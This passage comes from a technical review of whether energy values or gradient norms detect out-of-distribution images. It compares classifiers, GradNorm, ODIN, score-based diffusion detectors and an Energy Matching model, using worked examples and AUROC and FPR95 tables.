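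| iSUN (scenes) | 0.898 | 0.926 | 56% | 34% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.882 | 0.899 | 59% | 40% |
| Textures | 0.885 | 0.852 | 59% | 53% |
| SVHN | 0.919 | 0.910 | 48% | 36% |
| LSUN, cropped (scenes) | 0.957 | 0.984 | 31% | 8% |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 0.914 | 0.942 | 52% | 28% |

The energy did much better than chance on all six datasets, and its FPR95 was lower than the class probability's on each. Its AUROC was slightly lower on SVHN and clearly lower on textures, and only 0.01 higher on average. These results are good evidence for the reply as it applies to the energy, but little evidence about the energy's gradient.

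CIFAR-10 may also be a favourable case. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers whose training images all come from one visual domain, such as tissue slides or satellite images. Features that all the classes share, like the sensor or the staining, don't help tell them apart, so cross-entropy does not reward the network for representing them. On six of the eight datasets, the learned features varied in about as many effective dimensions as there were classes. Yang and colleagues prove that under such conditions the energies of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs can differ only slightly, though they present their bounds as a diagnosis rather than a tight estimate. They report FPR95 values above 50% for standard models even under extreme shifts. If the energy hardly responds to a change in the input, its gradient has almost no component in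 that direction.

### Confident inputs have large gradients

A one-dimensional example shows what the gradient test does with such an energy. Suppose two classes follow Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −2 and 2. A classifier with logits 2x and −2x gives exactly the right class probabilities, and its average logit is zero. Its energy and gradient norm are

E(x) = −log(2 cosh 2x), |E′(x)| = 2 tanh(2|x|).

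The true energy of the inputs is x²/2 − log(2 cosh 2x), up to a constant. Adding g(x) = −x²/2 to both logits gives this energy without changing any prediction.

| x | Probability of likelier class | Classifier's energy | Classifier's gradient norm | True energy | True gradient norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | −0.81 | 0.92 | −0.78 | 0.67 |
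| 2 | 0.9997 | −4.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.999994 | −6.00 | 2.00 | −1.50 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 1.0 | −600 | 2.00 | 44,400 | 298 |

The classifier's gradient norm is nearly at its maximum at a cluster centre, where the true gradient is almost zero. A test that flags large gradients would therefore rank typical inputs as more anomalous than the ambiguous ones near 0. It also can't distinguish 3 from 300, because the norm is about 2 at both. A test based on the energy itself would do even worse at 300, ranking it as far more normal than any real input. This energy doesn't define a density, since exp(−E(x)) grows without limit and Z is infinite. It lacks the term that grows with distance, x²/2, because that term is the same for both classes, so it cancels from the class probabilities and never affects the training loss.

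With more classes the pattern is similar. If the classifier is confident in class k, the gradient of the energy is close to −∇ₓf_k(x), so its norm is close to the steepness of that class's logit. If several classes are plausible, their logits' gradients partly cancel, and they cancel completely when all classes are equally likely and the average logit is constant. OOD images that produce uncertain predictions should therefore tend to have smaller gradients than in-distribution images, which is the reverse of the order that approximate mass requires. The exception would be a network whose logits happen to be much steeper around OOD images.

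The gradient norm doesn't keep growing with distance in larger networks either, at least with ReLU activations, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Such a network is piecewise linear, and within each piece the logits have the form Ax + b. There are finitely many pieces, so a straight line leading away from the data eventually stays in one, where the logits change at constant rates. The fastest-growing logit then takes nearly all the probability, and the gradient norm settles at the length of the corresponding row of A. For a Gaussian, by contrast, the norm grows in proportion to distance. If the average logit is zero, the fastest-growing logit rises without limit (unless all logits are constant along the line), so the energy falls without limit, as in the example. Pixel values have a fixed range, so real images can't go arbitrarily far from the data, but nothing in the loss makes the gradient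 norm grow with distance within that range.

### Methods that count a large gradient as normal

Some well-known detectors for ordinary classifiers do assume that normal inputs have the larger gradients. ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced, uses the input gradient indirectly. It divides the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, before the softmax. It then changes every pixel value by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the top class probability S, and accepts the image as normal if the new S is above a threshold. For small ε,

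log S(new image) ≈ log S(x) + ε ‖∇ₓ log S(x)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the components. The step therefore adds a gradient norm to the score, and a larger norm makes the image look more normal. Liang and colleagues found that a DenseNet (another type of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10 did tend to have larger gradient norms on CIFAR-10 images than on most OOD images. This also held when they compared images with the same softmax score.

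Compared with the plain class probability, ODIN cut that network's FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% and raised its AUROC from 0.953 to 0.991 on a set of cropped ImageNet pictures. The gain was smaller for a Wide-ResNet, whose FPR95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4% and whose AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.942. The gradient accounts for only part of these gains. According to the survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the temperature generally helps more than the change to the pixels. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the original method chose ε separately for each OOD dataset, using images from it. The 21 candidate values included zero, so the tuning could drop the pixel step wherever it made detection worse. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant.

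ODIN's gradient isn't the free energy's. It is

∇ₓ log S(x) = (1/T) [∇ₓf_top(x) − Σ_k p_k ∇ₓf_k(x)],

where the p_k are the probabilities at temperature T, and adding g to all logits leaves it unchanged. But at a temperature of 1,000 the probabilities are nearly equal, so the sum is close to the gradient of the average logit. If the average logit is constant, only the gradient of the top logit remains. At confident inputs, that gradient has nearly the same length as the free energy's. The measurements by Liang and colleagues are therefore indirect evidence that approximate mass would rank many OOD images backwards on an ordinary classifier.

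At T = 1, the two gradients can change in opposite directions. In the two-class example, as x increases from 0.25 to 3, the slope of log S, which is 4(1 − S), falls from 1.08 to 0.00002, while the slope of the free energy rises from 0.92 to 2. Even for a single classifier, then, whether a gradient test should treat large or small norms as a sign of out-of-distribution inputs depends on which function one differentiates.

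The same thing happens with gradients with respect to the weights. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduces GradNorm, which measures how far the class probabilities are from uniform, using the KL divergence, and takes the norm of its gradient with respect to the last layer's weights. This norm was larger on normal images than on out-of-distribution ones. When Huang et al. used the cross-entropy for the predicted class instead, normal images had the smaller gradients, and the two groups of images overlapped much more.

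GradNorm uses the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the class probabilities, which equals −E(x) − log K minus the average logit, where E(x) is the free energy. When the average logit is constant, the divergence's input gradient is the negative of the free energy's. GradNorm differentiates with respect to weights, so its results don't carry over directly to input gradients, but its assumption about the sign agrees with the two-class example.

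On a classifier trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.863 over four OOD datasets, compared with 0.827 for the energy and 0.793 for the highest class probability. Its average FPR95 was 55%, compared with 71% for the energy. GradNorm worked best with the weights of the last layer alone, and using the weights of all layers lowered the AUROC to 0.811.

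### Are the gradients necessary?

Huang and colleagues also showed that their score factors into two simple quantities:

GradNorm(x) = ‖h(x)‖₁ · Σ_k |1/K − p(k|x)|

at a temperature of 1. It is the size of the features multiplied by the distance of the prediction from uniform, and one can compute both in a forward pass. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, took this as their starting point and asked whether gradients contribute anything that the features and outputs don't already contain.

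They took existing classifiers for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and for each one used the other two datasets as OOD data, which gave six pairs. On these they tested seven scores based on weight gradients, each of them both for the last layer and for the whole network, and two scores based only on the class probabilities. Average AUROCs included:

| Detection score | Last layer | All layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
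| GradNorm | 0.906 | 0.892 |
| ExGrad (average gradient norm, weighted by class probability) | 0.925 | 0.926 |
| Output part of GradNorm, no gradient | 0.935 | – |
| Output part of ExGrad, no gradient | 0.933 | – |

The scores without gradients performed best, though by margins much smaller than the variation between dataset pairs. The worst of the seven gradient scores averages the gradients of log p(k|x), weighted by p(k|x), and then takes the norm. That average is zero for every input, because the probabilities add up to one. The score's AUROC of about 0.73 presumably comes from rounding errors, which may well be larger when the features are larger.

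On ImageNet, the output part of GradNorm, which uses only the probabilities, scored 0.816, compared with 0.864 for the full GradNorm. Multiplying the negative energy by the size of the features, which also requires no gradient, scored 0.879 and beat GradNorm on all four OOD datasets. A different measure of feature size raised this to 0.917, although Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that they chose it using the test data.

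They also tested a popular explanation for weight gradients, that an unfamiliar input would require changes throughout the network because its features are new. Their score measured how hard it is to fit the new input while still fitting known examples from every class. If the explanation were right, gradients from all layers should have helped. Instead, the AUROC was 0.787 with all layers and 0.925 with only the last one.

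I find this critique of GradNorm convincing, but its experiments didn't include input gradients, so it doesn't settle whether they are useful. A last-layer weight gradient is a product of features and outputs, so it contains no other information. An input gradient depends on every layer between the pixels and the logits, and two images with the same features and probabilities can have different input gradients. Experiments are needed to find out whether this extra information helps detection, and a fair test would compare the input-gradient norm with the confidence of the same network.

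A short literature search found no such test, nor any AUROC for the free energy's input-gradient norm on a classifier trained only with cross-entropy. The closest result is the comparison with JEM by Piland and colleagues, but it covers only the CIFAR-10 training images, and their table of detection results scores the ordinary classifier only by its highest class probability. The prediction that the test would rank inputs backwards therefore rests on the algebra and on ODIN's related gradient. Checking it would take little compute, since it needs one backward pass per image on a network that anyone can download.

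### Penalizing the gradient during training

A classifier can also be trained with a loss that depends on the energy, as in joint training. The simplest version is Piland and colleagues' penalized classifier, which they call a non-generative energy-based model. Its loss gives equal weight to the cross-entropy and to the norm of the energy's input gradient at the training images. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would reward large gradients, but it is clear from the text that they want small ones.) Adding g(x) to the logits changes the penalty, so the penalty narrows down the energy.

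The penalty doesn't narrow the energy down to the right one, though, because setting g = E makes the penalty exactly zero without changing any prediction. The gradient norm still detected OOD images about as well as JEM's, but an ordinary classifier's highest class probability did better on SVHN (0.93 against 0.71) and CIFAR-100 (0.85 against 0.76), and worse only on the interpolated images (0.75 against 0.81).

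The penalty's clearer benefit was better calibration, meaning a closer match between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy. The average gap between the two fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.7% to 3.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with JEM's gaps of 4.1% and 8.1%. The penalty also made the classifier harder to fool with small deliberate changes to the image, about as much as JEM's training did.

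Another approach trains on outliers. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier with a loss that pushes the energy of normal images below one threshold and the energy of a large collection of unrelated images above another. This reduced the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 33% to 3%. *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty on the energy's input gradient, applied to normal images and outliers that are already on the correct side of their thresholds.

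They reason that a tiny change to an image shouldn't change whether the detector flags it. If the energy changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance and an image's energy is 2 below the threshold, every image less than 4 units away is also below the threshold. Halving that limit doubles the distance. In their training runs, the gradient norm rose over time with or without the penalty, but much more slowly with it.

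The effect on detection was positive but uneven. These are averages over several OOD datasets, with energy as the detection score in every case:

| Training data and network | FPR95, energy loss only | FPR95, with gradient penalty | AUROC, energy loss only | AUROC, with gradient penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 11.1% | 7.9% | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 11.3% | 7.9% | 0.974 | 0.981 |
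| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 62.8% | 59.6% | 0.841 | 0.829 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 64.4% | 56.3% | 0.839 | 0.874 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, DenseNet | 45.2% | 47.3% | 0.886 | 0.901 |

On the ImageNet classes, the FPR95 rose slightly, then fell to 35.1% when Sharifi and colleagues also changed how they selected outliers for training. All of this fine-tuning lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a Wide-ResNet's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 88.2% with the energy loss, and the gradient penalty raised it only to 89.6%.

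The method's penalty on the input gradient makes the energy flat around both normal images and outliers. The method would therefore be poorly suited to detection by gradient norm, which needs the norm to differ between the two. A small gradient here makes the energy-based decision more stable, whether the input is classified as normal or as an outlier.

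## Score networks and diffusion models, which measure the gradient at many noise levels

A score network avoids the ambiguity in a classifier's energy by learning the gradient directly. It takes an image and a noise level, and outputs a vector with one component per pixel value. Training uses the same kind of denoising loss as the 2016 anomaly detector, so the output approximates the score function, ∇ₓ log p(x), of the data with that much noise added. Diffusion models use such networks to generate images, starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that sampling requires only the score, not Z. A detector can get the gradient from one forward pass, without a backward pass.

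### Gradients without an energy

If a vector field is the gradient of an energy, adding up the slope along any closed path gives zero, because the path ends at the same energy it started from. A network that outputs an arbitrary vector needn't have this property. Take the two-dimensional output

(−x₁ − c·x₂, −x₂ + c·x₁).

With c = 0, this is the score of a standard Gaussian. With c = 0.1, the arrows also rotate slightly around the centre. The slopes along the unit circle then add up to 0.63, so this field can't be the gradient of an energy function, for which they would add up to zero.

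*Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory* (2026) reports a small rotation of this kind in learned scores. Perfect training would remove it because, as *Give Me a Brake!* (2026) points out, the correct target at each noise level is a gradient. The rotation in the example increases the norm by only 0.5%, which would hardly affect a detector, but nothing in the loss keeps the rotation small far from the training data.

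A designer can ensure that the score is the gradient of an energy by making the network output an energy and differentiating it. This requires an extra backward pass, and *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) reports that it has given comparable but not better samples. Most diffusion models therefore have no explicit energy to compare with the gradient norm, only separate estimates of the likelihood.

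### How noise changes the gradient

Adding Gaussian noise to the data blurs the density, replacing its value at each point with a weighted average over the surroundings. If a component of the data is Gaussian with standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation t, the variances add. The slope of the energy changes from x/s² to

x/(s² + t²).

The slope shrinks most in the directions where the data vary least. For normal inputs x² averages s², so a component adds s²/(s² + t²)² to the mean squared gradient norm. For the broad and narrow components of the earlier Gaussian examples, this gives:

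| Noise t | Narrow component (s = 0.1) | Broad component (s = 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.0025 |

For a given t, the contribution is largest when s = t. Changing the noise level therefore changes which directions the norm responds to. In photographs, the norm responds mostly to fine detail at low noise, and more to coarse structure as the noise increases.

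Noise can also make an input between clusters stand out. In the earlier mixture of two Gaussians centred at −3 and 3, the slope at the midpoint was zero, about the same as at the cluster centres. The midpoint slope stays zero at every noise level by symmetry, but at t = 4 the clusters merge into a single wide hump and the slope at their centres rises to 0.09. Only about 0.4% of normal inputs have a slope below 0.01 at this noise level, so the midpoint's slope of zero is unusually small.

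In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) prove a similar reversal for a denoiser's reconstruction error. Their normal data lie on two parallel sheets, with the OOD data halfway between. Heavy noise hides which sheet an input came from, so the best possible denoiser outputs a point near the middle and reconstructs the OOD inputs better than the normal ones. Under light noise, the normal inputs have the lower error.

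The best noise level also depends on the OOD data. Barkley and colleagues computed their ratio of squared gradient norm to Laplacian at one fixed level and got AUROCs of 0.774 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.460 against CIFAR-100. Picking the best level for each pair in hindsight gave 0.964 and 0.768.

### Multiscale score matching

Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoided choosing a single noise level by using all of them. They illustrated the difficulty of choosing one with a one-dimensional density that had normal data around 10, sparse outliers around 30 and a small cluster of outliers around 50. Noise of size 0.1 was enough to give the sparse outliers large gradients. The cluster needed noise of size 20, but at that level the gradients of the sparse outliers overlapped with those of normal data.

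Their method has four steps:

1. Train a score network on normal images at 10 noise levels, from 0.01 to 1 in equal ratios, with pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Run every training image through the network at each level and record the norm of the output, scaled to allow for the noise level. Each image is now a list of 10 numbers.
3. Fit a simple density to these lists, such as a mixture of Gaussians.
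4. Flag a new image if its list has a low density.

With CIFAR-10 as normal data and SVHN as OOD data, the AUROC was 0.955 for the mixture of Gaussians and 0.967 for a small normalizing flow. Replacing the density with the distance to the nearest training lists raised the AUROC to 0.991. JEM's gradient norm had scored 0.83 on this pair a year earlier.

Several noise levels were necessary. At the lowest noise level alone, a network trained on FashionMNIST gave handwritten digits about the same norms as clothing. On CIFAR-10, detection was worse with one large noise level or with three levels than with ten.

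Mahmood and colleagues also trained on brain scans of children aged 9 to 11 and tested on younger children. The AUROC was 0.999 for one-year-olds, 0.997 for two-year-olds, 0.961 for four-year-olds and 0.950 for six-year-olds. The decline makes sense because brains look more adult as children grow. But the older and younger children came from different studies, so the network may have partly detected differences in scanning, and the 0.950 for six-year-olds could overstate how well it detects age.

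The result on SVHN held up in a later reimplementation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.957 on the same pair and an average of 0.945 over 12 pairs of datasets, but only 0.615 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

### What a fitted density does and doesn't assume

Fitting a density to the gradient norms of normal images gives a two-sided test, so nobody has to decide in advance whether small or large norms are anomalous. The density can also flag unusual combinations, such as a typical norm at low noise with a very small one at high noise, which could catch the midpoint between two clusters. Estimating a density over 10 norms is much easier than estimating one over 3,072 pixel values. Using all the noise levels also avoids having to choose one, which helps because, as *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale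 Score Matching Analysis* (2024) notes, one rarely knows beforehand which level suits the outliers.

In practice, out-of-distribution inputs can have larger or smaller score norms than normal data. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added up the squared score norms over noise levels and found lower totals on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, the normal data, so flagging large totals would have ranked the two backwards. Heng and colleagues fitted a density to the same kind of total, computed with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, and got an AUROC of 0.856. The likelihood of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gave an AUROC of 0.091.

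*Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), also cautions that a large score norm means the density changes steeply, not that it is low, and that the two "aren't strictly monotonically related". The survey still defines the norm as an anomaly score, partly because points between normal clusters should have a large gradient towards the nearest one. That isn't true at the midpoint between two clusters, where the gradients towards each cancel.

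Heng and colleagues justify the use of norms with a theorem that expresses the KL divergence between two distributions through the squared difference between their scores. They note that the theorem doesn't determine which distribution has the larger norms. It doesn't even guarantee that the norms differ, since two vectors can have the same length and point in different directions. Their own experiment illustrates this. A version of their detector, DiffPath, that reduces each image to a single norm had an AUROC of 0.500 at telling CIFAR-10 images from copies with the sign of every pixel value flipped. A version that also used signed sums reached 0.994.

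A fitted density still works only if OOD images have norms that are rare among normal images. If the norms of normal images vary widely and those of OOD images cluster around the most common normal value, the OOD images will look *more* normal than most normal images, and the AUROC will fall below 0.5. This might explain the 0.328 that Javid and colleagues list for DiffPath with SVHN as normal data and CelebA as OOD data. But Heng and colleagues report 0.979 for that pair, so a difference in implementation is at least as likely an explanation.

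### *Geometry over Density*: one model for many datasets

DiffPath uses one diffusion model for every detection task and fits a new density to each normal dataset. In *Geometry over Density*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked how few normal images such a detector needs. They kept a diffusion model trained on CelebA faces fixed and gave it 80 to 150 images of each new kind of normal data.

For each image, they add the same random noise pattern at 10 different strengths. At each strength the network predicts the noise, and its prediction ε_t equals the score multiplied by minus the size of the noise. They then compute two features:

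Path Energy = Σ_t ‖ε_t‖²

Dynamics Energy = Σ_t ‖ε_{t+1} − ε_t‖²

Path Energy measures the magnitude of the score. Dynamics Energy measures how much the predictions vary across noise levels, and would be zero if the network recovered the noise pattern perfectly every time. Each image is a point in the plane of these two values. The detection score is a smoothed distance from that point to the nearest reference images, so an image can be anomalous in any direction from them.

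The AUROCs were:

| Normal data | OOD: CIFAR-10 | OOD: SVHN | OOD: CelebA | OOD: CIFAR-100 | OOD: textures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.951 | 0.965 | 0.547 | 0.883 |
| SVHN | 0.973 | – | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.969 |
| CelebA | 0.995 | 1.000 | – | 0.991 | 0.996 |

The average is 0.937, slightly above the 0.931 of DiffPath, which also used a model trained on CelebA. But half of these pairs include CelebA, so the model had been trained on one of the two datasets being compared. On the other six pairs, both methods average 0.883. The paper's text also gives different figures for some pairs, including 0.774 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, although its discussion of limitations repeats the 0.547.

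The comparison with other methods is less informative. Li and colleagues list an average of 0.483 for multiscale score matching, using a network trained only on CIFAR-10 for all 12 pairs. Even on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where that is the right training data, their version scored 0.611, compared with at least 0.955 in the original paper. Heng and colleagues used a separate network for each normal dataset and measured an average of 0.945 for multiscale score matching on the same 12 pairs, which is higher than the new method's average. The new method's main advance is that it needs less data. Li and colleagues report that 100 reference images gave 97% of the performance of the full dataset, and a new task needs no training.

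Results across datasets can also depend on image processing. Heng and colleagues found that enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 64 by 64 pixels while shrinking CelebA images to that size raised one AUROC from 0.502 to 0.999, because the detector was detecting the blur from enlargement. The model in *Geometry over Density* works at 32 by 32, which avoids enlarging CIFAR-10, but shrinking only one of the datasets could leave similar traces and is worth checking.

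### The proof that is missing

Li and colleagues state as a proposition that OOD inputs have higher expected Path Energy and Dynamics Energy than normal ones, by a margin that grows with their distance from the normal data. They assume that the learned score is accurate on the training distribution and unreliable elsewhere, where the network "may produce arbitrary outputs". Arbitrary outputs could be small as well as large, so this assumption alone doesn't imply higher energies. They add that the network will probably make a larger correction if it pulls a distant input back towards the data.

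They acknowledge that this is intuition rather than a formal guarantee. They write that a rigorous proof would need bounds on the score's error for OOD inputs, an analysis of how the gap depends on the noise levels, and a geometric description of the normal data.

It would also need to restrict the kind of OOD data. Suppose the normal data follow a standard Gaussian and the OOD data have half the standard deviation. In 3,072 dimensions, the OOD inputs lie about half as far from the centre as the normal ones, and far from them. But the exact score gives the OOD inputs a lower Path Energy at every noise level, by 37.5% when image and noise have equal weight. A separate proof in the paper shows that squared magnitudes are the most efficient statistic for detecting a change in variance, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes that OOD predictions have higher variance.

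The paper's measurements also contradict the proposition. CelebA, the model's training data, had the highest mean Path Energy, at 5.62, compared with 4.21 for CIFAR-10 and 3.87 for SVHN. Dynamics Energy followed the same order, at 2.78, 2.15 and 1.89. Li and colleagues cite these results as support for their prediction, but a detector that flagged high energy would have ranked CelebA as the most anomalous. Their detector can still work because it only measures distance from the reference images. The standard deviations of Path Energy are large, 2.31 for CelebA and 1.24 for SVHN, so the near-perfect separation of these two datasets presumably comes from how the two features vary together.

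### Near misses

Detectors based on score norms do badly when the OOD images resemble the normal ones. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, multiscale score matching scored 0.615, DiffPath 0.590 and *Geometry over Density* 0.547. Li and colleagues suggest that their features capture coarse differences, such as those between faces and digits, but miss finer ones.

Measuring how the network's output changes with its input has worked better on this pair. Shoushtari and colleagues use the largest eigenvalues of the denoiser's matrix of derivatives, which reflect the curvature of the energy in individual directions, and report an AUROC of 0.884. Javid and colleagues combine reconstruction error with the sensitivity of the network's internal features and report 0.876. Barkley and colleagues use a ratio that divides by the sum of the curvature over all directions, and it scored only 0.477 even with two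 noise levels, so summing may discard too much information.

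## A 2026 test on a single static energy function

Energy Matching is a newer kind of generative model that, unlike most diffusion models, has an explicit energy. It generates images by descending the gradient of a single, fixed energy function. In *Energy Generative Modeling* (May 2026), Wang and colleagues compared the energy and its gradient norm on such a model. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and SVHN as OOD data, the gradient norm had an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.303 for the energy.

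### How Energy Matching shapes the energy

Balcerak, Amiranashvili and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Matching*, train the energy V in two phases. The first makes it slope down from noise to images. The algorithm pairs each training image x₁ in a batch with a Gaussian noise image x₀, choosing the pairs so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. It then picks a random point x_t on the straight line between two partners and minimises

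‖−∇V(x_t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖².

At every point on the line, the gradient should therefore point from the image towards the noise, and its norm should equal the distance between them. That distance is about 60 for CIFAR-10 if pixel values run from −1 to 1. The pairing matters because a static energy has only one gradient at each point, and lines that cross would require different gradients where they meet. *PotentialEP* (2026) notes that pairing images with nearby noise samples reduces these crossings.

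After the first phase, nothing in the energy function keeps a sample near the data once it arrives, and Balcerak and colleagues found that image quality fell sharply when sampling continued too long. The second phase therefore adds JEM-style training with Langevin samples, half of which start from noise and half from real images. This creates energy minima around the data while leaving the energy nearly linear farther away. On CIFAR-10, the first phase took 145,000 updates and the second took 2,000.

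The model generates good images. Its Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones (lower is better), was 3.34. The best earlier purely energy-based model that Balcerak and colleagues list scored 8.61.

The model's density is proportional to exp(−V(x)/0.01), so V differs from the usual energy by a factor of 100, which doesn't affect rankings. The identity between the mean squared gradient and the mean Laplacian becomes

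mean of ‖∇V‖² = 0.01 × mean of ΔV.

If V's curvature averaged 1 over the 3,072 directions, a typical gradient norm would be about 5.5. That is far below 60, so this kind of training seems well suited to a gradient test.

### Three scores from one checkpoint

Wang and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 checkpoint from *Energy Matching* and computed three scores:

1. the energy, V(x)
2. its gradient norm, ‖∇V(x)‖
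3. the displacement, which is the distance between x and the point reached after 30 steps of x ← x − η∇V(x), where η is the step size.

They used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as normal data. The OOD data were the SVHN test set and the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD). The AUROCs were:

| Detection score | SVHN | DTD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 0.303 | 0.533 |
| Gradient norm | 0.885 | 0.641 |
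| Displacement after 30 steps | 0.218 | 0.301 |

This is the clearest recent case of the gradient norm beating the energy on one network. Its lead on SVHN is 0.58, much larger than JEM's. The gradient norm also carries more information than the sign-reversed energy, which would have scored 0.697 on SVHN and 0.467 on textures.

The result comes from a single checkpoint, however, and Knopov's JEM runs suggest that another one might give quite different figures.

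The network has a time input left over from an earlier design. Balcerak and colleagues fixed it at 0 during training, but Wang and colleagues fixed it at 0.5 in their study. If both descriptions are accurate, the study tested the network at a setting it was never trained on. The comparison between the three scores would still be fair, but the energy function tested might not be the one that generates good images.

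### Why 30 steps reverse the ranking

Puzzlingly, the SVHN images tended to start with larger gradients than the CIFAR-10 images but end up closer to their starting points. After one step, the displacement is η‖∇V(x)‖, and η is the same for every image, so displacement must rank images exactly as the gradient norm does. Its AUROC on SVHN would therefore be 0.885 after one step, but it was 0.218 after 30 steps.

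If the gradient stayed the same along each path, 30 steps would multiply every displacement by 30 and leave the ranking unchanged. The energy must therefore curve substantially over the distance the images travel. One explanation is that OOD images tend to lie in narrow, steep valleys, while normal images lie on longer, gentler slopes. This explanation is an inference from the AUROCs, since Wang and colleagues don't explain the reversal or report the shape of the energy along the paths.

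A simple model shows how it would work. In a valley with energy ½ar², where a is the curvature and r the distance from the bottom, the gradient norm is ar and K steps move the image by

r · |1 − (1 − ηa)^K|.

With a step size of 0.01, two such valleys could give:

| | Narrow valley | Broad valley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curvature | 50 | 2 |
| Distance from the bottom | 0.2 | 2 |
| Gradient norm | 10 | 4 |
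| Energy above the bottom | 1 | 4 |
| Displacement after 1 step | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Displacement after 30 steps | 0.20 | 0.91 |

The image in the narrow valley descends farther over the first five steps, but by then it has almost reached the bottom and can go little farther. It also has the lower energy if the two valley floors are at similar heights. If house numbers lie in narrow valleys and CIFAR-10 images in broad ones, this would explain all three results on SVHN.

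Some measurements by Balcerak and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. They counted the directions in which V had near-zero curvature around individual CIFAR-10 images. Images that compress poorly had more of these flat directions, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the count and compressed file size. The energy is therefore steep in more directions around simple images, and house numbers are mostly simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles. But Balcerak and colleagues didn't measure SVHN images, and the explanation fits DTD less well because many textures are visually busy.

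The reversal could also come from steps that are too long. In a very steep valley, each step overshoots the bottom and lands on the other side. At a curvature of 200 and a step size of 0.01, the image jumps back and forth between two points, and after 30 steps it is exactly where it started, despite its large gradient. Wang and colleagues don't report their step size, so this remains possible. Repeating the test with half the step size and twice as many steps would help distinguish the two explanations, although both require strong curvature around the OOD images.

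A detector that flagged *small* displacements would have scored 0.782 on SVHN and 0.699 on textures, better than the gradient norm on textures. But Wang and colleagues based the score on the idea that points near flat regions of the energy barely move, which suggests flagging large displacements.

### A comparison with weak baselines

Wang and colleagues point out that the gradient norm's average AUROC of 0.763 exceeds those of four published baselines:

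| Model | SVHN | Textures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Glow | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| IGEBM | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Equilibrium Matching | 0.55 | 0.49 |

All four use a density or an energy as the score, so the comparison can't show whether Energy Matching has a better gradient than other models. IGEBM's gradient norm had already scored 0.84 on SVHN in 2019.

The baselines also leave out much stronger detectors. The PixelCNN++ and Glow figures come from *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection* (2023), whose results table includes four energy-based models that beat 0.885 on SVHN and 0.641 on textures. One of them, CLEL, scored 0.98 and 0.94. The 2023 paper's own best all-round model scored 0.98 and 0.80, using the energy itself as the detection score. That energy is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and training raises it at samples close to the normal data. So the 0.303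 for Energy Matching doesn't mean energies in general are poor detectors.

These omissions would matter more if Wang and colleagues were proposing a detector. Their paper is mainly about control theory, and they describe the experiment as a diagnostic study, "not as a contribution of new OOD methodology".

The paper also lists a third OOD dataset, images of uniform random noise, but its results table omits it. The energy would probably have detected these images well, because the first phase of training explicitly gives noise much higher energy than the data. The gradient norm might have done equally well, since the energy slopes steeply down from noise. The table therefore covers only the kinds of images on which the energy was most likely to perform poorly.

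### Equilibrium Matching and the same comparison

Wang and Du (2025), in *Equilibrium Matching*, also train a single static gradient on lines between noise and images. Their target gradient shrinks to zero at the image, so they don't need a second phase with Langevin dynamics. In the version they found best, the target stays proportional to the full distance between noise and image for the first 80% of the way, then falls linearly to zero. The network's input doesn't include a point's position along the line.

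Wang and Du designed the gradient norm to vanish at real images, but they use it only to decide when to stop generating an image. Stopping once the norm fell below 10 reduced the computation to 40% with little loss of quality. For detection, they instead trained a variant that outputs an energy and used its value. The AUROC was 0.55 on SVHN, 0.49 on textures and 1.00 on a set of constant images. The average of 0.68 is the best in their comparison, but it would be 0.52 without the constant images.

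*Give Me a Brake!* makes the missing comparison. It trains the energy variant on CIFAR-10 with two architectures, a U-Net (a convolutional network common in diffusion models) and a transformer, and computes both scores for each.

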